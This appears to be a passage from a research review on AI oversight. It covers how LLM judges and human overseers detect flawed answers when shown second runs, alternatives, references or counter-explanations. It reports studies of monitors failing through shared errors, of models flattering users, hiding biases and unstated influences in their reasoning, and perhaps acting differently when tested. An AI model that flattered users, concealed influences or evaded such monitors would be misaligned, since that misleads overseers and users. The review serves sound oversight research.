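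LLM judges also fail to use evidence available to them. With TV at 1, a 20-line program scored 100% on Xu's test, while nine LLM judges averaged 60.9%. When Xu told seven of them to check whether the value was the right kind for the request, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Judges may therefore be able to catch some apparently invisible faults with a better instruction instead of a second output.

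### Running the second request or imagining it

Showing the overseer a second output can overcome the limit because sound and faulty systems can produce different pairs of outputs even when their single outputs look alike. In Xu's test, the second run repeats the customer's request after the other customers' data has changed. A sound system gives the same address again, and a faulty one may not.

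This suggests a method that takes less compute, in which the judge imagines the second run. Xu compared actual and imagined second runs using the same rule: block the reply if the requested value differs between runs, and otherwise approve it.

| What the LLM judge had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
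| The correct value from the customer's records | 68.2% | 100% |

When the judges imagined the second run, their predictions matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, although a random guess among the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. Most often they repeated the value they had already seen.

The second run also did much less good without the rule. Even with the correct value in front of them, judges averaged only 68.2%, so they evidently didn't work out for themselves that they should compare it with the reply. (Six judges took part in that condition, and nine in the others.)

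Xu ran a similar test on flattery with 40 factual claims and seven judges. The judges saw only cases where the model had agreed with the user, so a flattering model and an honest one looked identical. They scored 49.6% with one output and 50.2% when they imagined a second. A real second run, in which the user took the opposite view, raised the average to 80.6%, and adding the rule raised it to 83.9%. But individual judges ranged from 50% to 100% with the rule, and it lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. A developer who has tested a judge on data leaks can't assume it will also catch flattery.

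Tripathi and colleagues found that judges are more easily distracted when they compare two answers, and these pairs might raise the same problem. Xu replies that the judge here has to check whether one detail is the same, not decide which output is better. That should help, but nobody has yet tested whether an attacker could plant distractors in the second run.

### Harmless differences and false alarms

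Language models rarely word an answer the same way twice. If an overseer rejects an output whenever two runs differ at all, her false-alarm rate equals the chance that two sound runs differ. For a chatbot, that chance is close to 100%, so she has to decide which differences count.

The more details an overseer compares, the more false alarms she gets. If a reply has ten details, and each has a 10% chance of varying harmlessly between runs, two sound replies will differ somewhere about 65% of the time. If she compares only one detail, false alarms fall to 10%, but she will miss any fault in the other nine.

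Xu found the same trade-off with LLM judges by adding a second detail, mentioned in passing, to each reply. Judges that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in it and raised almost no false alarms, but caught just 1.4% of leaks in the second detail. Judges that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the second detail but also flagged 75.7% of sound replies.

Comparing many pairs of outputs can separate a real influence from harmless variation. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, while a bias pushes mostly one way. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this difference to test for hidden influences on loan decisions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of each of 2,500 applications, which differed only in what they said about the applicant's religion.

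In one pair, the model rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts, then approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. It didn't give religion as a reason either time. That flip could have been chance, but across all the pairs the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests.

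Small effects take many runs to detect. According to Xu's analysis, halving the size of the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The loan test also shows that the model is biased but not which decisions the bias changed, so an overseer can't use it to decide whether to approve a particular application.

### Editing prompts to explain behaviour

Most of these checks start with an influence that someone already suspects, although Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose candidates after reading a sample of the applications. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from unexpected behaviour and search for its cause. They use a system called CHIVE, developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme, which collects 30 responses to a prompt and has a language model look through them for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then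 edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes, collecting 30 new responses for each edit. Finally, an LLM judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. The code could return numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The agent suspected that the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

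Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an overseer could predict the effect of an edit without running it. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change Gemma's behaviour. The area under its ROC curve was 0.814, so given one edit that changed the behaviour and one that didn't, it would rate the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time. Three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity didn't help, with scores between 0.808 and 0.812. One tool's output stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

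Opus did far better here than Xu's judges did when they imagined a second run, probably because Xu deliberately removed every clue from the first output, whereas a reader of Gemma's code can see the misleading names. Karvonen and colleagues also left out behaviour that changed unpredictably with small changes in wording. So imagining a second run can give a reasonable guess when the cause is visible in the exchange, but running the edit is still much better, and a full investigation costs only $1 or $2.

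Some edits are hard to design. For example, an overseer who wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test can't simply delete the suspicion. Internal tools are most attractive in such cases, but Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

### Training models to reveal what influenced them

Running every request twice is expensive, so researchers have tried using paired runs in training, to make a model's single outputs more revealing.

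Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, then tested them on flattery, which the training hadn't targeted. A user gave an opinion on who was at fault in a conflict, the model agreed, and the researchers asked whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B always answered yes, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. After training, they were 82% and 9%. A much larger Qwen model's hit rate rose only from 0% to 11%, with no false alarms.

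Qwen3-8B probably wasn't introspecting, because another model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. Even so, the method is spreading, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used CHIVE to produce training data for a newer Qwen model.

Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training targets the reasoning that models write before they answer. They add a hint to a question, such as the user's or a professor's opinion, and run the model with and without it. A second model reads the reasoning from the run with the hint and predicts the answer from the run without it. If the prediction is correct, they train the first model to imitate that reasoning. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to be more open about the hint, and they train on the new version if it leads to a correct prediction.

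After this training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, stated that it would go along with the user's view, and answered no. It was still flattering the user, but an overseer could now detect the flattery from one output. The training had raised TV in Xu's bound.

On a set of logic questions, an LLM judge that read the reasoning caught 87% of answers that depended on a hint, up from 12%, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. Overall, the judge's accuracy rose by about 35 points for planted hints, but only by about 2 when the second question differed in a more general way, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. With Qwen3-235B, a score that combines hits and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Reasoning that mentions no influence is therefore evidence only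 against the kinds of influence that the training covered.

### Consistent mistakes

An inconsistency between two outputs doesn't show which one is wrong. When the model judges the doughnut without seeing the user's opinion, that opinion can't sway it, but its verdict may still be mistaken. The two World Cup forecasts could both be wrong.

Passing a consistency check is also weak evidence that a model is right. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large inconsistencies between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large inconsistencies between its answers to reworded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Xu acknowledges that a model might also behave consistently only when it detects that it is being tested.

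A model can also make the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models factual questions and sampled 15 further answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same wrong meaning. A detector that measures how much the answers vary had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The definition almost guarantees this failure. The worrying result is that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, even though they made far fewer errors that varied.

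Asking a different model can help catch errors that a model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Overseers can share mistakes too, so some researchers test them with pairs of contradictory claims.

A model that has never learned that simvastatin and clarithromycin interact will leave out the warning however the woman words her question, so a consistency check won't detect the omission. Gringras's comparison of the answers given to a patient and a psychiatrist worked only because Claude Opus could explain how to taper alprazolam.

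## Whether the alternative improves detection or shifts the threshold

Supporters of comparison, debate and consistency checks all expect a second text to help overseers catch more flaws. A fairly simple experiment could test whether the second text makes overseers better at detecting flaws (a higher d') or only more suspicious (a lower threshold), but hardly anyone has run it.

### The experiment that would settle it

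Researchers would start with chatbot answers that experts had already checked, half of them flawed. They would randomly assign overseers to see each answer either alone or beside an alternative, and ask everyone whether the answer is flawed. They could then calculate d' and the threshold for each group.

Overseers have to be asked the same question with and without the alternative, because picking the flawed answer out of a pair is easier than judging one answer alone, so accuracy would rise even if d' didn't. It would also help to give a third group extra reading without a second answer, such as a general article about antibiotics, since any benefit might otherwise come from spending longer on the problem.

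If d' is about 1, each group in the experiment would have to make roughly 600 judgements of flawed answers and 600 of sound ones to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 in d'.

No published study seems to have used this design with people judging chatbot answers. Two similar experiments on other material had conflicting results. Kumar and colleagues' LLM judge had a lower d' when it saw a correct summary beside the one it was checking, whereas Colloff and Wixted's witnesses were better at judging a suspect when similar faces surrounded him. Perhaps the results differ because the LLM judge already had the original article, so the second summary added no information, while the witnesses had only their memories. If so, an alternative should help most when the overseer lacks the relevant information, like a lay rater judging an answer about simvastatin.

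### LLM judges given more to read

The clearest case of a moving threshold comes from Chen and colleagues, who collected 4,551 judgements from five LLM judges on 19 restaurant recommendations. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The judge saw four candidates, some customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation. In the flawed version, the assistant recommended a restaurant where a reviewer had complained about an $80 meal. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. These are the results when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described:

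| Account of checking | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| A step for each requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The longest accounts led judges to reject correct work 21 percentage points more often, and there were almost no errors left for them to catch. It is less certain that d' stayed the same, because d' is hard to estimate when a judge catches nearly every error.

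In about 60% of the false alarms, the judge wrote that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews removed this complaint and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Even with labels, three of the five judges rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer, often because no review confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement. The rejection rate barely changed for the other two, both Claude Opus models. The judge with the most false alarms reported nearly the same average confidence when it rejected correct work (94.4 out of 100) as when it accepted it (94.9).

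Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth showing only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That assumes half of the recommendations are flawed. If one in ten were flawed, the same arithmetic would give a ratio of about 135.

Earlier scores can also make judges harsher. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts said the text was a revision and gave its previous score, which was really a random number below the pass mark. Across about 185,000 valid scores, seven of the eight judges scored the texts lower on average when they saw this information. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1, but didn't clearly change for two of the Llama models.

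In a follow-up test on selected models and tasks, seeing a failing previous score mattered more than how low that score was. This looks more like a stricter threshold than ordinary anchoring, in which a previous score of 1 should pull the new score down further than a 3.5 would. However, nobody had established which of the 20 texts deserved to pass, so d' can't be calculated.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested a classification task from industry, where people had supplied the correct labels. A wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the judge's error corrections and changed 10% of its correct judgements to the wrong label. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the drop in scores on the fixed texts, but the warning limited the loss of accuracy on the industry task.

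Neither study showed the judges an alternative answer. Their results make it plausible that an alternative would shift the threshold too, because it would also give judges more claims to doubt. But an alternative can supply missing information, which Chen and colleagues' judges didn't need because they always had the review that exposed the error.

### Translators with two versions in view

The closest study of people comes from translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of news, either one translation at a time or with two translations of the same passage side by side. The same three translators marked each translation both ways, each time highlighting every error and recording its type and severity. The study covered 377 passages translated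 from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German.

Translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations together. When the same error appeared in both translations from Chinese, they highlighted it identically 68% of the time, up from 27% when they saw the translations separately. For German the figure rose from 45% to 79%. They also marked a larger number of serious errors of meaning in the translations from Chinese. They had previously put some of these down to style or terminology, but a check of 50 passages found many that they hadn't marked at all. There was no similar increase for German.

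Supporters of comparison would predict this result, but it doesn't establish that d' rose, because there was no answer key and some of the newly marked errors may have been false alarms. Song and colleagues point out that the translation systems' overall scores stayed stable. But they had rescaled each translator's scores to a common average and spread, which could hide a general increase in harshness.

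The order wasn't random either. The translators worked on single translations in 2023 and on pairs in 2024, so they had already seen the material when they worked on pairs. Their consistency between translations they never saw side by side also rose, from 27% to 47% for Chinese. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons had sharpened the translators' standards, but practice might also explain the rise.

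### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with two possible answers per question. People made a first guess and then questioned GPT-3.5, whose own answer was right on three of the four questions. Before talking to it, a randomly assigned half of them read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

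People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. Someone who began undecided would have ended up about 74% confident in it on average, compared with 83% for someone who hadn't read the arguments. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the difference wasn't significant. The model alone scored 75%.

It isn't clear whether the arguments made people more discerning or only more sceptical. People who read them were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, and since overall accuracy didn't fall, they can't have lost much when it was right. For example, if they gained 20 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong and four points overall, they would have lost only about one point on the rest, which would be a real improvement in d'.

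But that analysis was exploratory. In a planned test, the arguments had no significant effect on how well people followed the model when it was right and rejected its answer when it was wrong. People's probability estimates were also less accurate with the arguments, by a measure that penalises confident mistakes. Everyone knew both possible answers from the start, so the experiment, like debate experiments, tested the effect of arguments rather than of seeing an alternative.

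Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 simply switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, people ran a rough consistency check of their own by getting the model to contradict itself, working out the answer by asking in different ways, or both.

### Agreement, contradictions and sources

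People often treat agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people at a university a single GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers, all to the same question. Questionnaires found no significant effect on trust or workload, but the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. In interviews, one person who saw the same main answer every time said, "I wouldn't even check Google."

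One question was a riddle about who has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa. It can't be Keira, because she is the oldest child in her family, but eight of the ten answers in one set opened by naming her. An overseer who went with the majority would have been wrong. One participant, who saw the answers disagree, responded better by concluding that the model had "no idea what it's talking about".

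Swoopes and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught more errors. In principle, people who become more suspicious only when a model's answers disagree should be better at detecting errors (a higher d'), because models are wrong more often on those questions. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, seeing ten answers would reassure people more than seeing one.

A contradiction within a single answer can also make people less likely to accept it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI. In one wrong answer, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself,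 and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. None of the explanations for right answers did, so the result doesn't show whether people would also reject a right answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

Kim and colleagues did vary two other features for right and wrong answers alike: whether the AI explained its answer and whether it linked to sources. Their published rates give these values of d' and the threshold:

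| Shown with the AI's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

With no help, d' was negative because the study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever the AI said. Sources raised d' by about half a unit and hardly moved the threshold. Like a trusted reference answer, a source gives the overseer something independent to check against, though it isn't an alternative answer. The gain is surprising given that 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source.

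### Reasons to doubt the AI

A counter-explanation gives reasons why an AI's advice might be wrong, and it often mentions another possible answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations on graduates answering science questions and on doctors making diagnoses, with 30 graduates or 20 doctors in each condition. For each of 30 problems, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

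Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried showing counter-explanations only when trust was above 8. When trust was that high, people accepted wrong advice 10–23% less often than people who never saw counter-explanations, and their accuracy rose by 8–20%. The combined rate of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice fell by 19–36%, so in at least some of the tests, people must also have rejected right advice less often. Greater suspicion would have made them reject it more often, which suggests that they became better at telling right advice from wrong.

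The extra information may not explain all of the benefit. In a separate test with the science questions, a forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced acceptance of wrong advice and improved accuracy, although it gave people no new information. Counter-explanations also helped less when they appeared on every problem. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust who always saw them did worse than people who never saw them. An overseer who sees an alternative beside every answer might likewise stop reading it carefully. Unlike these participants, she usually wouldn't find out afterwards whether she had been right.

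### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Some of the evidence that people can oversee a stronger model may not involve detecting errors. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who got the answer right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The pattern was the same in a repeat of the study with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

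This strategy can produce high scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. Alone, she scores 55%. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, she scores 76%, well above what either scores alone. But she has caught only errors that she could have caught without help. On the other questions her d' is zero, and as the model improves, fewer of its errors are on questions she can answer.

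The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, which could explain the pattern by itself. The pattern also didn't appear on questions about long stories that people didn't have time to read. Few people could have known those answers already, so the strategy can't explain their performance on those questions.

### Judging before looking

An overseer could protect herself from anchoring by writing down her own verdict before she sees the alternative. A fair test would randomly assign people to judge before or after seeing it. The test would include both good and bad alternatives, because committing to a verdict first might block useful influence as well as harmful influence. None of these studies varied the order, so the evidence is indirect.

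A first judgement gives little protection if it is only a guess. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, again on law, medicine and Lojban. People estimated which answer was right, saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some treated it as confirmed when they found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards" the AI. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but they were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the rest. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to help.

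People with more expertise seem harder to sway. In Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), *EduPanel*, 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI judge's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, leaving 26 usable planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the AI's accurate scores, for a d' of about 1.1. They noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

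The experts rarely changed their ratings, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was accurate. Not revising is usually the right response to a planted error, and only 17% of the revisions in those cases moved towards the false score. But experts who stick to their first verdict may also ignore good advice. Doctors did this in a study by Srinivasan and Thomason, where they also decided before seeing the AI's diagnosis. When their trust in the AI was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

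Dong and colleagues' experts did benefit somewhat from the AI's unaltered scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, though no control group rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice may account for part of the drop. The AI judge also flagged some things that the experts had missed. One video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts had accepted it as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

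## How the choice of alternative changes the verdict

An overseer may send the clarithromycin reply back if she sees it beside one that mentions simvastatin, but approve the same flawed reply if she sees it beside one that gets the dose wrong. A fair test of whether comparison improves oversight therefore has to specify which alternative the overseer sees.

### Strong, middling and weak baselines

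In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline for ranking the others. Five LLM judges also compared every pair of models on all 750 requests, which took 866,250 comparisons. This let the researchers check how closely each baseline's ranking matched the ranking from all the pairs.

Models of middling strength made the best baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B. The published correlation implies that the ranking based on it differed from the full ranking on the order of only 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with 21 pairs in a different order. Very weak baselines also did badly.

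To see why, suppose that model A would beat model B on 60% of requests, but an evaluator compares each of them only with a baseline. If their results are independent, the Bradley–Terry model gives these figures:

| Baseline | A beats it | B beats it | Only one of them beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Middling | 55% | 45% | 51% |
| Very weak | 98% | 97% | 5% |

When A and B both lose to the baseline, the evaluator learns nothing about which of them is better. With the very strong baseline, this happens on 95% of requests. Over 100 requests, A would win about three times and B about twice, and chance could easily reverse that order.

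In the real data, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests. The judge could also call a win slight or clear, so two models that both lost to o3 sometimes got different verdicts. Even so, two models' verdicts differed on only 45% of requests when each was compared with o3, versus 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that evaluators using o3 as the baseline would need 1,372 requests to reliably detect a small difference between two models, nearly twice as many as the test contains.

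They also compared the rankings with one based on people's votes. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When every pair was compared, switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18. The choice of baseline seems to matter about as much as the choice of judge, though having 22 baselines and only five judges tends to widen the range for baselines.

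These results are about ranking models, which is a different task from finding a flaw in one answer. An overseer reviewing the clarithromycin reply doesn't need an alternative of similar quality. A much stronger model may be the most likely to mention simvastatin, which would make its answer useful even if it beat every other answer. The judges recorded only which answer they preferred, so the study can't show which baseline would expose the most flaws.

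### When both answers have the same flaw

Even a strong alternative doesn't help an overseer find a flaw in the answer under review if it repeats that flaw. If the alternative repeats a flaw with probability s, comparing the two answers can expose at most a share 1 − s of flaws. That limit is 80 flaws in 100 when s is 0.2, and 20 when s is 0.8. An overseer who notices 70% of the differences that reveal flaws would find 56 flaws in the first case and 14 in the second.

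The overseer may also find some flaws unaided. Suppose she would catch 30% of flaws alone, and the same 30% of those the alternative repeats. If s is the share of flaws that the alternative repeats, the most she could catch with it is 1 − 0.7s, which is 86% when s is 0.2 and 44% when s is 0.8. The true limit is probably lower, because she would often miss a flaw that two models share.

Nobody seems to have measured s for long answers with missing warnings, but multiple-choice questions provide some evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models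 shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages are higher than s because they leave out cases where the second model is right. If the second model correctly answers half of the questions the first gets wrong and matches the first model's error on 60% of the rest, s is 0.3.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An overseer who saw all 15 answers would nearly always see the right one, but majority vote would be a poor way to identify it.

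### What two overseers can miss together

Two overseers who check the same answer can also share errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models that judged whether short claims were true. They examined both the models' yes-or-no answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

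They call it false agreement when two overseers both accept a false claim. If the overseers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, false agreement must lie within these bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The rate of false agreement, where both overseers make the same mistake, can't exceed the better overseer's error rate, and it reaches that rate only if the other overseer makes all the same mistakes. With error rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.5%, and disagreement would expose 90% of the better overseer's mistakes. This share is 1 − s, where s is the share of the better overseer's mistakes that the other also makes. In the experiments, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

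Researchers can calculate false agreement only if they know which claims are false. To find some shared errors without that knowledge, Gorbett and colleagues paired contradictory claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are consistently wrong and the test misses the error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the pairs revealed between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. The test missed most of the rest because the models were consistently wrong.

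Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, reduced the correlation between their errors but did not consistently reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

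Diversity helped so little because false agreement also depends on how often each overseer is wrong:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two overseers each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, they agree in accepting 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this false agreement to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A developer who picks a less accurate model for the sake of variety could easily end up with more false agreement.

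LLM judges also give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine LLM judges mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. This bias remained after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

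Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would explain. If that trend has continued, newer models make fewer errors, but a second model is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

### Sampled answers and trusted references

A correct reference answer avoids the problem of shared errors. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps on questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance. LLM judges marked each answer with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, or with a reference that a person had written or corrected. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with human graders on questions they had themselves answered wrongly (1 is perfect agreement).

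| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the three figures were much closer, at 0.46, 0.52 and 0.59. The human reference thus helped most where GPT-4o lacked the knowledge, and another answer from GPT-4o helped little on those questions. Some of the gain may come from the human graders having seen the same references.

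Some references in use are unreliable. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 wrote that the points (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) lie on a straight line and so don't form a triangle, but they form a triangle with an area of 3.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Dongryeol Lee and colleagues gave 13 LLM judges false references. The judges were told to grade answers against the reference, so they scored points for following it even when it was false. On science questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% with correct references to 49.8% with random false ones. It often rejected answers that matched the false reference, apparently because the reference conflicted with its own knowledge. When the false references were plausible, its score fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 followed false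 references at least 95% of the time on every dataset.

A judge like GPT-4o is protected from some bad references, but it may also reject a good one that contradicts outdated information from its training. With a judge like GPT-5, mistakes in the reference carry over into the verdicts. GPT-4o was also less likely to reject plausible errors, which are the kind that people who write references are most likely to make. The experiment doesn't show how well either judge would spot a false reference if instructed to look for one.

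Even a correct reference can mislead when there are many acceptable answers, as Kumar and colleagues found with news summaries. But providing a reference alongside the source material raised balanced accuracy by about five percentage points in their test on 500 pairs of answers to questions with a single right answer.

A judge given the source document for a different question found 76% of the real errors, compared with 61% for a judge given no source. But it also raised more false alarms, 20.9 per sound answer compared with 12.4. The document contained no information about the errors, so the judge was probably just flagging more text and hitting some errors by luck.

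A judge also has to apply the reference to an answer that may solve the problem differently. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four LLM judges a reference solution and a marking scheme for 14 school mathematics problems. On 224 answers from real students, the judges' marks were wrong by two or more points in 26% to 49% of cases. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, none of the new marks differed from the first by two or more points.

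The same judges were more accurate on answers from language models than on answers from students. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was wrong by two or more points on 13% of the models' answers and 29% of the students'. Mao and colleagues found that the models' mistakes fell into a few tight clusters, while the students' varied much more. This suggests that an alternative from a person would be less likely to repeat a model's flaw, although they didn't test that.

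### Scored examples from other requests

Developers sometimes show a judge an answer to a different request, along with its score, to illustrate the scoring scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 requests. The judge scored four answers to each request separately, from 1 to 10. A result counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

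| Example in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A good answer | 72.4% |
| A bad answer | 73.8% |
| One of each | about 73% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% |

(The figure for "one of each" is an average of the results for each category of request.)

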